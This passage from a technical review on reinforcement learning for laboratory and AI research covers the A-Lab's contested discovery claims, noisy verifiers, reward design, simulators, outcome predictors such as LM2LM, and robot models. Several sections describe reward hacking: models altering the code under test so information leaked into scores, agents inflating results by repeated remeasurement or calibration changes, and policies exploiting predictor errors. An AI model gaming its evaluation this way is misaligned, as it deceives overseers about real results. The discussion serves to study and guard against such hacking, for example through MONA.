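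Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues replied formally in *Author Correction*, which *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) dates to 2026. They say they had meant "new to the prediction platform", not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake and checked the other 40 reported successes by hand, confirming 36 and judging four inconclusive. Outside reviewers assessed the new analysis. These 36 differ from the 36 in the table, which include two compounds made with human help and leave out seven that made up less than half of their samples.

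The correction gives up the claim that the materials were new to science. The team's reanalysis is the stronger evidence on whether the A-Lab made its targets, because it used the original measurements and went through peer review. But it shows only that the target was present, sometimes alongside large amounts of other compounds, and it still accepts disordered versions. A reward for making the target, ordered or disordered, would have been wrong for at most four of the 40 successes, but according to Leeman and colleagues, a reward for making a material new to science would have been wrong for all of them.

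### What a model would have learned

What a model would learn from the A-Lab's score depends on which decisions the model makes. If people choose the targets and the model chooses only ingredients and temperatures, it would learn mostly sound chemistry. This is because the ingredients have to react to form even a disordered version of the target, and a recipe that leaves them unreacted would score 0.

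If the model had also chosen the targets, it could have scored well by proposing ordered versions of known disordered materials. The database lists them as undiscovered, the materials form readily, and the scan appears to confirm them. Leeman and colleagues think two-thirds of the claimed successes were of this kind. Training would have made such proposals more common, so the recorded discovery rate would have risen while the laboratory discovered nothing. Running more experiments wouldn't have corrected this, because each one would have repeated the same error.

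A model rewarded only for success would also tend to choose targets similar to materials chemists have already made. Machine-learning models trained on published syntheses supplied the recipes for 30 of the 36 confirmed compounds, and these recipes worked more often when the target closely resembled a known material.

Leeman and colleagues propose claiming a new material only if known ones can't explain the measurement, and a better reward would follow that standard. The laboratory could fit each pattern twice, with and without the target among the candidates, and base the reward on how much including the target improves the fit. The tin and antimony sample would then receive almost no reward, because Leeman and colleagues explained its pattern with two known compounds. This method would require a complete list of known materials, including disordered ones, which are often missing from the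 databases.

### A failed run or a wrong idea?

A low score can mean that a machine failed, that the recipe was unsuitable or that the target can't exist, and the A-Lab had cases of each.

| Cause of failure | Example | How the researchers identified it |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Broken crucibles destroyed about 0.5 percent of samples | A person removed the sample and recorded the loss |
| Lost ingredient | Phosphate evaporated during attempts to make CaCr2P2O9 | The product had 0.37 phosphorus atoms per metal atom, instead of 0.66 |
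| Too little heat | Y3Ga3In2O12 didn't form at first | It formed at a higher temperature |
| Wrong prediction | Every attempt at La5Mn5O16 produced LaMnO3 instead | Calculations wrongly describe the well-known LaMnO3 as highly unstable |

A training run should leave out the broken crucibles, because they give no information about the recipe. The evaporated phosphate and the low temperature are real failures of those recipes, so a reward of 0 is fair as long as the model doesn't learn that the target is impossible. The last case is useful evidence against the prediction. A model that received only the reward couldn't distinguish the four cases.

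Recorded breakdowns are a fairly small problem. Over 18 months and 2,455 samples, the A-Lab's equipment had an average exception rate of 3.9 percent, and staff could usually fix the fault and continue. To catch unrecorded breakdowns, a laboratory can include a reliable recipe in every batch and discard the batch if that recipe fails.

Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, measured a much larger problem in experiments that run entirely on computers. One language model proposed ways to improve the training of another, and a coding model implemented each proposal, which was then tested on a cluster of GPUs. On one task, 84 percent of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's ideas ran when it implemented them itself, but only 42 percent ran when GPT-5 implemented them. In the reinforcement learning experiments, an idea that failed to run got a reward of 0, so at least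 half of the workable ideas could have scored 0 because of the coding model.

Leaving out every failed run, however, would keep the model from learning to avoid proposals that reliably fail, such as ideas too complicated for anyone to implement or powders that jam the dispenser every time. Where the budget allows, the laboratory can repeat a failed run once and give a 0 only if it fails again.

### When most hits are false

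Suppose a test wrongly passes a fraction f+ of failures and wrongly rejects a fraction f− of successes. An action that truly succeeds with probability q will appear to succeed with probability

q(1 − f−) + (1 − q)f+ = f+ + (1 − f+ − f−)q

Errors with a false positive rate f+ and a false negative rate f− shrink the difference in expected reward between any two actions by a factor of 1 − f+ − f−. With 5 percent false positives and 20 percent false negatives, the factor is 0.75. A recipe that works 30 percent of the time appears to work 27.5 percent of the time, and one that works 10 percent of the time appears to work 12.5 percent of the time. The better recipe still scores higher, but showing this takes about 1.8 times as many trials as it would without errors. If the two error rates add up to 1, the reward contains no information, and if they add up to more than 1, training favours the worse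 recipe.

Suppose the same test examines 10,000 samples, of which 1 percent are real successes. It detects 80 of the 100 successes and wrongly passes 495 of the 9,900 failures. Only 80 of the 575 reported hits, about 14 percent, are real.

GRPO would give these false hits a lot of influence because, as calculated earlier, a lone success in a group of eight gets an advantage of +2.65. At these rates, about a third of groups would contain a false hit and only 6 percent a real one that the test detects, so most updates would reinforce failures. Unlike real successes, random false hits have no recipe in common, so their effects would partly cancel out over many updates. A laboratory that can run only 100 updates can't rely on that.

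Retesting every reported hit would remove most of the false ones. Of the 80 real hits, 64 would pass a second test, as would 25 of the 495 false ones, so 72 percent of the remaining hits would be real. This requires only 575 extra tests, an increase of about 6 percent.

A second test helps only if its errors are independent of the first test's. A blocked pipette or a speck of dirt probably won't affect both samples. But the A-Lab's method would misread a disordered material the same way every time, so the laboratory would need a different instrument or a human expert. The formula also fails when errors are systematic, because it assumes the same error rates for every action. Suppose one strategy discovers new materials 10 percent of the time. Another never does, but the test wrongly passes 60 percent of its samples. Training would favour the second strategy.

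*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies the same two error rates in RLVR, where a program may reject a correct answer or accept a wrong one. The researchers added two corrections for these errors to GRPO. Both improved reasoning, whether the checker's errors were artificial or real, and one was more stable when errors were frequent. They also used an appeals process to estimate how often the checker rejected correct answers. A laboratory could similarly send a random selection of its failures for expert analysis. If its test is less accurate for some kinds of sample than others, the laboratory would need a separate estimate for each kind.

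### Hits, improvements, predictions and information

Even an accurate measurement doesn't determine what to reward. One example is the A-Lab's search for CaFe2P2O9, the only one of the 36 compounds for which Leeman and colleagues marked none of their four problems.

The first four recipes, heated to 1,100 °C, produced glassy samples with little of the target. The A-Lab's planning program then tested the same ingredients at 800 °C to see what formed along the way. All four recipes had produced the same two phosphates, which have little tendency to react further. The program therefore tried combinations of ingredients not yet known to form those phosphates. One combination formed a different intermediate and, at 1,000 °C, produced a sample that was 75 percent target.

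If each recipe were a separate episode and only successful recipes received a reward, the low-temperature experiments would get 0. A language model trained this way would learn to skip them, even though they led to the solution. Treating the whole search as one episode would fix this, because the final success would reinforce every step. But each series of furnace runs would produce only one reward, so the model would have far fewer episodes to train on.

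Another option is to reward each result by how much it improves on the previous best. This keeps rewarding progress after the first success, but it is sensitive to measurement noise. If a sample that is 50 percent pure is measured at 60 percent, a later sample correctly measured at 55 percent earns no reward.

The laboratory could also reward correct predictions. The model would state the probability p of success before each experiment and receive

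1 − (p − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure. A model that gives a failing recipe a 10 percent chance of success earns 0.99, while one that always answers 50 percent earns 0.75. Failed experiments are then as useful for training as successful ones. But if the model also chooses the experiments, it can earn the most by choosing those with obvious results. Someone else has to choose them, or this reward has to be one part of a larger score.

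Rewarding information gained would encourage the opposite choice. An experiment that decides between two equally likely explanations for a failure provides one bit of information, while one with a certain outcome provides none. The A-Lab's failures were highly informative in this sense. During its campaign, the lab identified 88 reactions between pairs of compounds and used them to rule out up to 80 percent of the possible recipes for some targets without testing them. But the size of the reward depends on the probabilities the model assigned to the outcomes beforehand. If the model reports these probabilities itself, it can increase its reward by overstating its uncertainty.

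The safest of these rewards is probably a measured yield, with the whole search treated as one episode. A measured yield is the hardest to earn without making the material, and scoring the search as a whole gives the diagnostic experiments credit too. The other rewards are more useful as small additions when successes are too rare to learn from.

### The average attempt or the best one

Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average reward, but a laboratory would often prefer one excellent material and many failures to a hundred mediocre ones. Si and colleagues tested whether improving the average also improves the best result.

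In one study, researchers trained Qwen3-30B with GRPO to propose changes to the training of other language models. In one task, they tested each proposal by training a small model for 25 minutes, and the reward was 1 divided by that model's prediction error. The original training program would have scored 0.307. Over 68 updates, each based on 128 proposals, the average reward rose from 0.194 to 0.246. In the other task, training a model to solve maths problems, the average rose from 0.253 to 0.343. The best reward in each batch fluctuated without a clear upward trend in either task.

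Training severely narrowed the range of ideas. In the first task, the number of proposals that either swapped one standard component for another or averaged saved copies of the model's weights rose from 51 of 128 in the first batch to 119 by the end. The model's reasoning before each proposal also became much shorter. Proposals that followed longer reasoning had failed to run more often, and the researchers suspect that these were more complex ideas. Because a failed run scored 0, the model could raise its average by proposing changes that reliably ran, whether or not they beat the original program. The researchers tried adding earlier results to the prompt, rewarding longer reasoning and penalising similar ideas, but saw no clear early benefit and stopped those runs.

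Evolutionary search was more successful than reinforcement learning. It leaves the weights unchanged and puts good earlier ideas in the prompt so that a model can combine and vary them. Within ten rounds, it raised accuracy on the maths task from 48.0 to 69.4 percent, slightly above the best student's result in a Stanford course. On the other task, it cut the training time from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, although the best human solution took 2.1 minutes. The comparison doesn't show that search is better in general, because the search used Claude and GPT-5 models while the reinforcement learning used a smaller one. With two of the three models used for the search, results stopped improving early.

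*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) changes the objective itself. Its method, TTT-Discover, trains a model on a single problem while trying to solve it, and reinforces the best attempts much more strongly than the average ones. In simplified form, it maximises

J = (1/β) × log E[e^(βR)]

where R is the reward, E is the average over attempts and β sets how strongly high rewards count. When β is close to 0, J is the average reward. As β grows, J approaches the maximum.

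Suppose a safe strategy always scores 0.6. A risky one scores 1.0 a tenth of the time and 0.4 otherwise, which averages 0.46.

| β | Safe strategy | Risky strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.77 |

Ordinary training would favor the safe strategy, while training with a β of 5 or more would favor the risky one. A fixed β works poorly because a large value makes early training unstable and a small one gives almost no signal later, when improvements are tiny. TTT-Discover therefore adjusts β for each group of attempts. According to *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026), the method sets β so that the weights are about as concentrated as they would be if half the attempts shared all the weight equally.

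This objective removes the incentive to settle for safe, average ideas, but it doesn't guarantee variety. *CURIO* (2026) warns that favouring high rewards more strongly may reduce exploration of promising directions that score poorly at first. It adds a curiosity bonus based on how badly a second model predicts changes in the policy's internal state as the policy writes. A laboratory should be careful about applying the same idea to instrument readings, because noisy readings are always hard to predict and would keep earning the bonus.

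Noise also makes the best result look better than it is. In OpenAI and Ginkgo's protein experiments, copies of the same mixture typically varied by 17 percent even after the process improved. If a laboratory tested 512 equally good mixtures once each with that much noise, the highest reading would be about 50 percent above the true value. An objective that favours the maximum would reinforce the mixture with that reading most strongly. A laboratory that rewards its best attempts should therefore repeat the top few measurements before updating the model.

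### Why long episodes are easier to exploit

Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. While Si and colleagues were developing their system, models repeatedly changed the program under test so that information about future words leaked into its predictions. The researchers then fixed the evaluation settings and had the program predict one word at a time in the final test. For the maths task, they kept the evaluation code in a separate file that the coding model couldn't open or change.

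Long episodes provide more opportunities for this. An agent that only writes a recipe can affect the score only through the recipe, but one that runs a whole project may also choose which samples to measure, set up the instrument, decide when to repeat a test and write the analysis program. If a test has a false-positive rate of 5 percent and its errors are independent, an agent that can remeasure a failed sample 14 times has about an even chance of getting a pass. Each repeat would look like ordinary caution to someone reviewing the steps one at a time.

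End-to-end training also reinforces actions that set up a later hack. Suppose an agent changes a calibration setting early in a project, and the change inflates every reading weeks later. The high final score makes the early change more likely in future episodes, even if nobody notices that the change caused the score. An inspector would have to understand the whole plan to object to it, and the plan could be spread over thousands of actions.

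*MONA* (2025) proposes a training method that removes this incentive. Its full name is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning without discounting, the credit for an action at step t includes all later rewards:

r_t + r_(t+1) + … + r_T

MONA replaces this sum with two terms for the current step:

r_t + a_t

Here a_t is an estimate, made by a human or model overseer, of how much the action improves future prospects. The early change to the calibration setting would earn credit only if the overseer thought it was a good idea at the time, and the inflated readings would not add to that credit later.

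These approval scores resemble the process rewards described earlier, but MONA never passes a later result back to an earlier action, so training doesn't encourage a sequence of steps whose purpose the overseer can't see. The model could still learn to fool the overseer or the instrument within a single step. *MONA* treats this as a good trade because single-step hacks are easier to address.

The method would shorten the wait for feedback in a laboratory, because an overseer can judge a choice of ingredients in minutes, while the furnace takes most of a day. But the model would no longer learn directly from the measured result which early choices were good. The result could affect that learning only by changing the overseer's later judgements.

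This limits long-range planning to what the overseer can foresee. A chemist would probably approve the low-temperature tests in the search for CaFe2P2O9, because chemists understand why intermediates matter. But if a model began a synthesis with a step no chemist expected to help, it would get little approval for that step, even if the step led to a new material every time. End-to-end training would reinforce the step after its first success, but it would reinforce an unnoticed change to the calibration in the same way.

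## Can simulators, predictors or shorter tasks replace the slow result?

Developers have also tried substitutes for slow results that don't need an overseer to judge every step. They reward the policy based on previously recorded results, a simulator's output, another model's prediction of an experiment's result, or performance on a shorter task within the long one. All of these give a score quickly, but the score can differ from what the laboratory would have measured.

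### Questions with recorded answers

Chemists have published the results of many experiments, and each record can become a question with a known answer. If two ingredients reacted to form a compound, the question can give the ingredients and ask for the compound. A program then compares the policy's answer with the record. Because the slow experiments were done years ago, training can proceed as it does in RLVR.

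Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, used this approach to train ether0, a model with 24 billion parameters. The answers to their 640,730 problems are molecules or reactions, which the model writes in SMILES, a text notation for atoms and bonds. The researchers needed several kinds of check.

| Problem | How the program scores an answer | Number of problems |
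|---|---|---|
| Predict the product of a reaction | Compares it with the recorded product | 61,205 |
| Propose a molecule with a given formula and chemical groups | Counts the atoms and looks for the groups | 74,562 |
| Make a molecule more or less soluble | Uses a learned model to predict solubility | 115,977 |
| Propose a one-step route to a molecule | Uses a learned model to predict the product, and checks that suppliers sell the ingredients | 67,252 |
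| Choose a molecule by smell, toxicity or another measured property | Multiple choice among measured options | About 16,000 |

Past measurements can't be used to score an action that nobody has tried. If the policy invents a molecule, its solubility won't be in any database, so Narayanan and colleagues had to use a predictor. For properties such as smell, which no predictor could estimate accurately, they limited the policy to options with known measurements. The policy could learn to pick the best molecule on the list, but it could not be rewarded for proposing a better one.

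On reaction prediction, ether0 reached 70 percent accuracy after 46,000 training examples. A specialised model called the Molecular Transformer reached 64 percent after training on almost 480,000 reactions, and less than 30 percent when the researchers retrained it on ether0's smaller dataset. However, these counts exclude the vast amount of text used to train the general language model behind ether0, while the retrained Molecular Transformer had no earlier training. On the multiple-choice questions, which were much scarcer, ether0 scored 50.1 percent, slightly below OpenAI's o1 at 52.2 percent.

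Groups in which every attempt fails were still a problem in training ether0, even though its answers could be scored quickly. DeepSeek-R1, which wrote the first worked examples for ether0, succeeded less than 1 percent of the time on many of the tasks. During training, up to 90 percent of a batch could consist of groups whose attempts all got the same score. The researchers therefore stored problems on which the policy had recently had mixed results and drew part of each batch from them. A laboratory could do the same with old experiments, but it doesn't know in advance which new ones will give mixed results.

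Some answers to the open-ended problems passed the program's checks but contained fragments that chemists would want to avoid. The researchers removed these answers from the training examples and, near the end of training, gave extra reward for better molecules. *OwkinZero* (2025), from the drug-discovery company Owkin, reports similar training on more than 300,000 questions about topics such as which proteins make good drug targets.

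### Simulators can score new designs

A simulator calculates a result from equations or fitted formulas, so it can score a design that nobody has tried. *SCIDESIGNBENCH* (van Dijk and Vrkic, 2026) contains 520 design tasks in 14 fields, including drug dosing, optical coatings and chemical reactors. The model reads a goal, such as a target concentration of a drug in the blood, and writes a design. A program runs the design through a simulator and checks whether the result meets the goal. Thirteen of the 14 simulators take at most about 130 milliseconds. The slowest, which calculates how well a molecule fits into a protein, takes up to 10 seconds.

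The best of the seven models in the study on first attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.5, succeeded 29 percent of the time across ten fields. With up to 20 rounds of feedback from the simulator, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 76 percent. Newer models would probably do better, but van Dijk and Vrkic wanted to train a small model that would produce good designs on its first attempt, without calling the simulator.

The researchers first trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, to imitate successful designs. They then applied GRPO with 32 attempts per task. When training the model to modify drug molecules, they gave each molecule 1 point for every target it met and 5 more if it met all of them. A molecule with three targets would earn 2 points for meeting two of them and 8 for meeting all three.

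| Task | Success after imitation | Success after GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Modify a molecule to meet drug-property targets | 30% | 41% |
| Choose a dose and how often to give it | 24% | 36% |
| Modify a molecule to bind to a protein | 42% | 59% |

The model improved on tasks kept separate from training, but it remained behind the best larger models on dosing from scratch and on protein binding. On the hardest binding tasks it scored 0 percent before and after training, even though it could earn a bonus for partial improvements in binding. The first two scores come from steps 700 and 600 of 800-step runs. If Van Dijk and Vrkic chose those steps because the scores were high, the gains are somewhat overstated.

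A policy trained this way learns from the simulator's approximation of the world. The drug-property simulator calculates features such as molecular weight, the number of rings and an estimate of how well the molecule dissolves in fat, but not what the molecule does in a body. The binding simulator uses simplified physical equations, so a molecule with an excellent score may still bind poorly in a test tube. Van Dijk and Vrkic saw no sign of reward hacking, but they warn that the results may not carry over to more accurate simulators. In robotics, transferring policies from simulation to real machines is its own research field.

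### A simulated laboratory with a budget

Real experimenters also have to decide what to measure and when the evidence is good enough. *Openhagen Worlds* (Lorup, 2026) provides simulated environments that reward these decisions. The main suite has 27 kinds of environment, from puzzles about counterfeit coins to simulated chemistry. Lorup admitted a difficulty level only if a scripted expert solved at least 75 percent of its test cases and scripts that skipped the reasoning solved no more than 25 to 35 percent. Two further environments simulate laboratory work but didn't go through this test.

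In the first, called a replication world, a scientist claims that a treatment works. The model receives the original data, a log of problems during the experiment and a budget for new work. It spends the budget on measurements and on experimental units. A unit is the smallest thing that can get a different treatment. If a treatment goes into the water of whole cages of mice, the unit is the cage, because all the mice in it drink the same water. If a cage cost $100 and a measurement $5, $2,000 would buy 16 cages with 5 measurements each or 10 cages with 20 each. The second plan has 200 measurements instead of 80, but only 10 independent units instead of 16.

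The model can make up to seven tool calls, for example to analyse the data, check the design or run a replication. It must decide whether to retain the claim, revise it, reject it or call the evidence insufficient. The reward is 1 only if every decision follows the laboratory's stated rule, the analysis uses the right unit and exclusions, the replication fits the budget, and every number comes from a tool or the brief. Otherwise it is 0.

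In the second environment, a method-comparison world, the model has to find out whether a new medical analyser can replace an existing method. It chooses how many patient samples to test with both methods and over what range, then commits to an answer at two medically important values.

Lorup trained a 9-billion-parameter model in two runs with a variant of GRPO. The first run used only replication worlds, and the second replaced a third of them with method-comparison worlds. Each update used 24 new worlds with 8 attempts at each. The 16 updates required 3,072 attempts, which took 9.4 hours on one GPU in the first run. Lorup then tested the model from each run on 30 replication worlds and 8 method-comparison worlds that neither model had seen.

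| Model | Replication success | Change (95% interval) | Method-comparison success | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.221 | | 0.141 | |
| Trained on replication only | 0.721 | +0.500 (0.400 to 0.596) | 0.125 | −0.016 (−0.078 to 0.062) |
| Trained on both | 0.583 | +0.362 (0.283 to 0.446) | 0.328 | +0.188 (0.078 to 0.281) |

This model therefore learned a great deal in 16 updates from just one pass/fail score per simulated experiment. The intervals cover variation between test worlds but not between training runs, since Lorup trained each model only once. The first model also beat DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a fast commercial model, which scored 0.446 on replication. But Lorup held Flash to the small model's token limits, which cut off some of Flash's answers.

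Evidence that the skill carries over to other laboratory work is weak. On a broader test of laboratory data analysis, the replication-trained model's score rose from 0.501 to 0.605, while Flash scored 0.849 with a larger token limit. The trained model improved because it finished more answers in the right format. Its accuracy didn't change on questions it answered both before and after training, and it solved four of the seven problems with real data, down from six.

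A correct answer in a simulator can also come from bad science. In another experiment, Lorup trained the 9-billion-parameter model to imitate successful episodes, most of them its own. One environment asks for the joint effect of several causes, which a careful experimenter would find by changing them and observing the result. Before training, the model skipped that experiment in 5 of 23 episodes and estimated the effect from existing data. After training, it did so in 19 of 24. Such estimates fall within the accepted error only 7 to 16 percent of the time, but the model's overall success rate in this environment was also low, so lucky estimates could easily make up much of what it imitated. Lorup recommends keeping a successful episode for training only if it includes the relevant experiment.

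### Predicting a result without running the experiment

Many experiments have no good simulator. For these, an outcome predictor can learn from past results, and its prediction becomes the reward. *rbio1* (Istrate, Milletari and colleagues, 2025) used one to train a language model with 3 billion parameters on questions about cells. A typical question asks whether reducing the activity of one gene would change the activity of another in a given type of cell.

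Biohub's *Reasoning with cells* describes its language model, rBio, as trained on virtual cell simulations. In the main test, the simulated cell was a small two-layer neural network trained on real experiments on three cell lines. The researchers used its predictions for a fourth line to reward rBio. On that fourth line, rBio did about as well as models trained on real data. It found more of the true effects and was about as good at ruling out false ones. Training on both real results and predictions worked better than training on either alone.

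The reward is the predicted probability, so it reflects the predictor's uncertainty. If the predictor gives an effect a probability of 0.8, a "yes" gets a reward of 0.8 and a "no" gets 0.2. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group, which removes this information. If the answers in a group differ only in whether they say "yes" or "no", rewards of 0.8 and 0.2 have the same effect on the policy as rewards of 0.55 and 0.45.

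The policy in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* has a harder job because it designs the experiments. Each task specifies a small language model, an amount of training and a standard training recipe. The policy, Qwen3.8-27B, reads this description and up to eight earlier results, then proposes a change to the recipe. The gain is the standard recipe's prediction error minus the error with the change. One of the larger experiments takes about 45 GPU-hours, so running all 25,600 proposals of a typical reinforcement learning run at that size would cost more than $16 million.

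The method, LM2LM, therefore uses another language model, GPT-6 Sol, to predict each gain. The researchers put records of real experiments in the predictor's prompt, starting with 100, so that it can compare a new proposal with changes that helped or harmed similar models. They don't retrain the predictor.

They then turn the prediction into a reward by dividing it by a typical size for that task and limiting the result to between −6 and 6, so that one extreme prediction can't dominate an update. Proposals that take an unusual approach get a small bonus. Repeats of earlier experiments score below every valid new proposal in the group, and proposals that can't run usually get −6.

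Over 96 updates, the policy learned from about 24,600 predicted gains, but the researchers ran only 200 experiments to produce records for the predictor. To test the result, they ran new proposals for models and training budgets that the policy hadn't seen. The table covers the tests on language models that write text from left to right.

| Source of proposals | Average gain (thousandths of a bit per byte) | Proposals that made the model worse |
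|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | −7.9 | 70% |
| Qwen with 300 real records in its prompt | 4.0 | 41% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.5 | 53% |
| GPT-6 Sol with 300 real records in its prompt | 6.2 | 30% |
| Qwen trained to imitate proposals from the 300 records | −12.2 | 72% |
| Qwen trained with LM2LM | 17.1 | 39% |

LM2LM also had the highest average on diffusion models, where harmful proposals fell from 60 to 8 percent. Reinforcement learning on predictions therefore produced real improvements, but imitating past experiments didn't. The total cost was about $56,000, compared with $60,000 for collecting the 300 records.

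The average makes LM2LM's lead over GPT-6 Sol look more consistent than it was. Much of the lead came from one family of models, Qwen3, without which LM2LM averaged 4.4 and the best alternative 3.1. Compared case by case on ordinary language models, LM2LM beat GPT-6 Sol with records only 52 percent of the time. On another family, NanoChat, LM2LM's average proposal still made the model slightly worse.

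### How a policy comes to exploit a predictor

Suppose a policy makes eight equally good proposals, and the predictor's errors have a standard deviation of 1. On average, the prediction for the top-rated proposal will be 1.42 too high, because the highest of eight predictions usually has a large positive error. GRPO then makes that proposal more likely. Measurement noise causes the same problem in a laboratory, but a second measurement has a fresh error. A predictor is likely to repeat its error each time the policy makes the same proposal, so training keeps reinforcing that proposal, even if the policy has no plan to deceive the predictor.

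This happened in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* when the researchers never updated the predictor's records. One proposal changed how much text a NanoChat model reads before each weight update, a change that the initial records didn't include. The predictor scored it between +0.7 and +1.25 on the reward scale, but the real value was about −1.5. The proposal rose from 30 to 79 percent of the policy's suggestions for NanoChat by update 64.

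The predictor also got worse at ranking proposals as the policy changed. It ordered 72 percent of pairs correctly after 16 updates but only 37 percent after 128. The second figure is worse than chance because the policy had shifted towards proposals that the predictor overrated.

LM2LM limits this by running some of the policy's own proposals. After updates 16, 40 and 64, the researchers ran 31 to 38 of the highest-rated ones and added the results to the predictor's prompt. Seven proposals in the first batch included the bad NanoChat change, and five of them made the model worse. The predictor then rated the change at −1.66, and the change's share fell to 8 percent. With a fourth round of real runs, the predictor still ranked 61 percent of pairs correctly after 128 updates.

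The choice of experiments mattered as much as their number. All three methods below used 200 real runs.

| How the researchers chose the second 100 runs | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Top-rated proposals from the current policy | 17.1 |
| Random experiments added before training | 14.8 |
| Random proposals from the current policy | 10.8 |

Random selection missed the NanoChat change in the first round. It also included a misleading success, a change that happened to reduce one OLMo model's error by 1.43 percent. The predictor began to favour that change, which then made up 53 percent of the policy's later proposals for OLMo models, although it did harm on average. One unrepresentative result in the prompt can therefore influence thousands of rewards, so retesting unexpected successes is even more important here.

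The paper mentions another method, WMRL, which rescales the predictions at every training step to fit real results. Rescaling keeps the predictions in the same order, so it can correct a predictor that exaggerates all gains but not one that ranks a harmful change above a useful one.

If each result took three days, 96 updates on real results would take 288 days. With LM2LM's schedule, a laboratory would wait for four batches, the first with 100 results and the other three smaller. This would take 12 days if the laboratory could run all the experiments in a batch at the same time. The work described here did not test this schedule in a physical laboratory. GPT-6 Sol may also have learned much more about training language models, a subject with a large public literature, than about an unfamiliar chemical reaction.

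### Training on the pieces

Another substitute is a shorter task. A developer can train a model to search, write code or analyse a table, using tasks that can each be scored quickly, and then have it combine these skills on a long project. Lambert suspects in Interconnects that this is how the research and coding agents of 2025 worked. His example is Deep Research, an OpenAI product that searches the web and may generate millions of tokens for one question.

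OpenAI said it had trained Deep Research on "real-world tasks requiring browser and Python tool use" with the methods behind o1. Lambert takes this to mean that training made the model more reliable at individual steps, while prompting and longer running times made long projects possible. His reading is plausible, but OpenAI's statement doesn't specify how long the tasks were or what the reward measured. Lambert also points out that judging a finished research report depends more on human preferences than on facts a program can check.

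Later work from other developers includes both approaches. To make ether0, Narayanan and colleagues trained seven specialists on different chemistry tasks, taught one model to imitate their correct answers, and then trained it on all the tasks together. LM2LM rewards single proposals and leaves complete research projects to future work. Lorup trained end to end, rewarding only the final result of a simulated experiment, but the episodes had at most 16,384 tokens, about a sixtieth the length of the shortest ones Lambert had in mind.

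Training a model on each step separately may not teach it to carry results from one step to the next. Lorup tested this with series of linked problems about one hidden system, in which later problems depend on earlier answers. In the series of eight or more problems that Flash finished, it got the first answer right more than 80 percent of the time and the eighth only 38 percent. Lorup notes that the later problems are no harder by themselves. In the five-problem series, about half of the failures began with a wrong answer to the first or second problem. Some of these errors occurred because Flash's token limit cut off its reasoning.

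The replication-trained model shows a similar limit. It didn't improve on method comparison, and its score on complete workflows built from real cancer studies rose only from 0.447 to 0.454. The model trained on both environments scored 0.553 on the workflows, down from 0.658 four updates earlier. Training on several parts of a workflow may therefore help a model complete the whole, but the evidence is weak because the workflows come from only three experiments.

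Van Dijk and Vrkic found that good first attempts didn't guarantee good use of feedback. Sonnet 4.5 led on first attempts, but Opus 4.6 led after 20 rounds. Training on short tasks is a sensible way to make success on the long task common enough to learn from, but some episodes still need to cover the whole project to reward the policy for using early results correctly later on.

### Dividing the budget

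A laboratory with a predictor has to decide how many predictions to buy for each real trial. One approach is to predict the reward for n attempts, run a random m of them for real, and use the real results to correct the predictions. If ρ is the correlation between predicted and real rewards, and σ² is the variance of the real rewards, the corrected estimate of the average reward has variance

V = σ² × ((1 − ρ²)/m + ρ²/n)

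With no useful predictor, ρ is 0 and only the real trials count. With a perfect one, ρ is 1 and only the number of predictions matters. For a fixed budget, V is smallest when

n/m = (ρ/√(1 − ρ²)) × √(cost of a real trial / cost of a prediction)

Suppose a laboratory has $20,000, each real trial costs $39, as in Ginkgo's protein test, and each prediction costs 4 cents. Without a predictor, the laboratory could afford about 513 trials.

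| Correlation of predictions with real results | Predictions per real trial | Real trials | Predictions | Equivalent number of real trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 508 | 5,000 | 550 |
| 0.6 | 23 | 501 | 11,700 | 760 |
| 0.9 | 64 | 481 | 31,000 | 2,380 |

Even with the best of these predictors, the laboratory should spend about 94 percent of the money on real trials. A small share of the budget buys thousands of predictions, and the remaining uncertainty comes mostly from their errors. LM2LM followed roughly this pattern. Its real runs cost about $200 each and its predictions about 3.5 cents, and the predicted advantages had a correlation of 0.5 to 0.7 with the real ones. For a correlation of 0.6, the formula gives just under 60 predictions per real run. The researchers used about 120 and spent 98 percent of their data budget on real runs, although they used the predictions directly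 as rewards instead of correcting them with the formula.

The formula assumes that the real trials are a random sample, but LM2LM did better by testing the top-rated proposals. A laboratory can combine the two approaches, for example by testing top-rated proposals four times as often as the rest and giving each of their results a quarter of the weight when correcting the average. The predictor would still receive every result at full weight.

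The laboratory should also spread its 500 trials over training, because the correlation changes as the policy learns. With five batches of 100, it could measure the correlation again after each batch and adjust the number of predictions. If the correlation fell from 0.6 to 0.3, the predictions would increase the value of the real trials by less than a tenth. The laboratory should then stop training on predictions until new results improve the predictor.

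## What has reinforcement learning on real robots achieved?

Most robot tasks give a result within minutes, so robot experiments show how well reinforcement learning works when feedback is sparse and expensive but not slow.

### Why robots begin by copying people

Many recent robot studies use vision-language-action models. Developers start with a language model that can also process images, then train it to output robot movements in response to camera images and a written instruction. One example is π∗0.6, from the robotics company Physical Intelligence (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025). Its main part is a version of Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters. Given the instruction "make me an espresso" and images from three cameras, the model first writes its next sub-task, such as "pick up the coffee cup". A second network, with 860 million parameters, then produces joint angles and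 gripper commands for 50 time steps per second.

These models learn their basic skills by imitation. A person steers a robot through a task by remote control, and the model learns to reproduce the recorded movements. A robot that moved its arms at random would almost never fold a shirt, so it would have almost no successes to learn from, and it might damage itself. Physical Intelligence pre-trained π∗0.6 on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many kinds of robot. Even simple skills can require a lot of practice. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) reports that an early large project, QT-Opt, trained a robot to pick things up using more than 580,000 real grasps, about 11 times the 51,200 trials discussed earlier.

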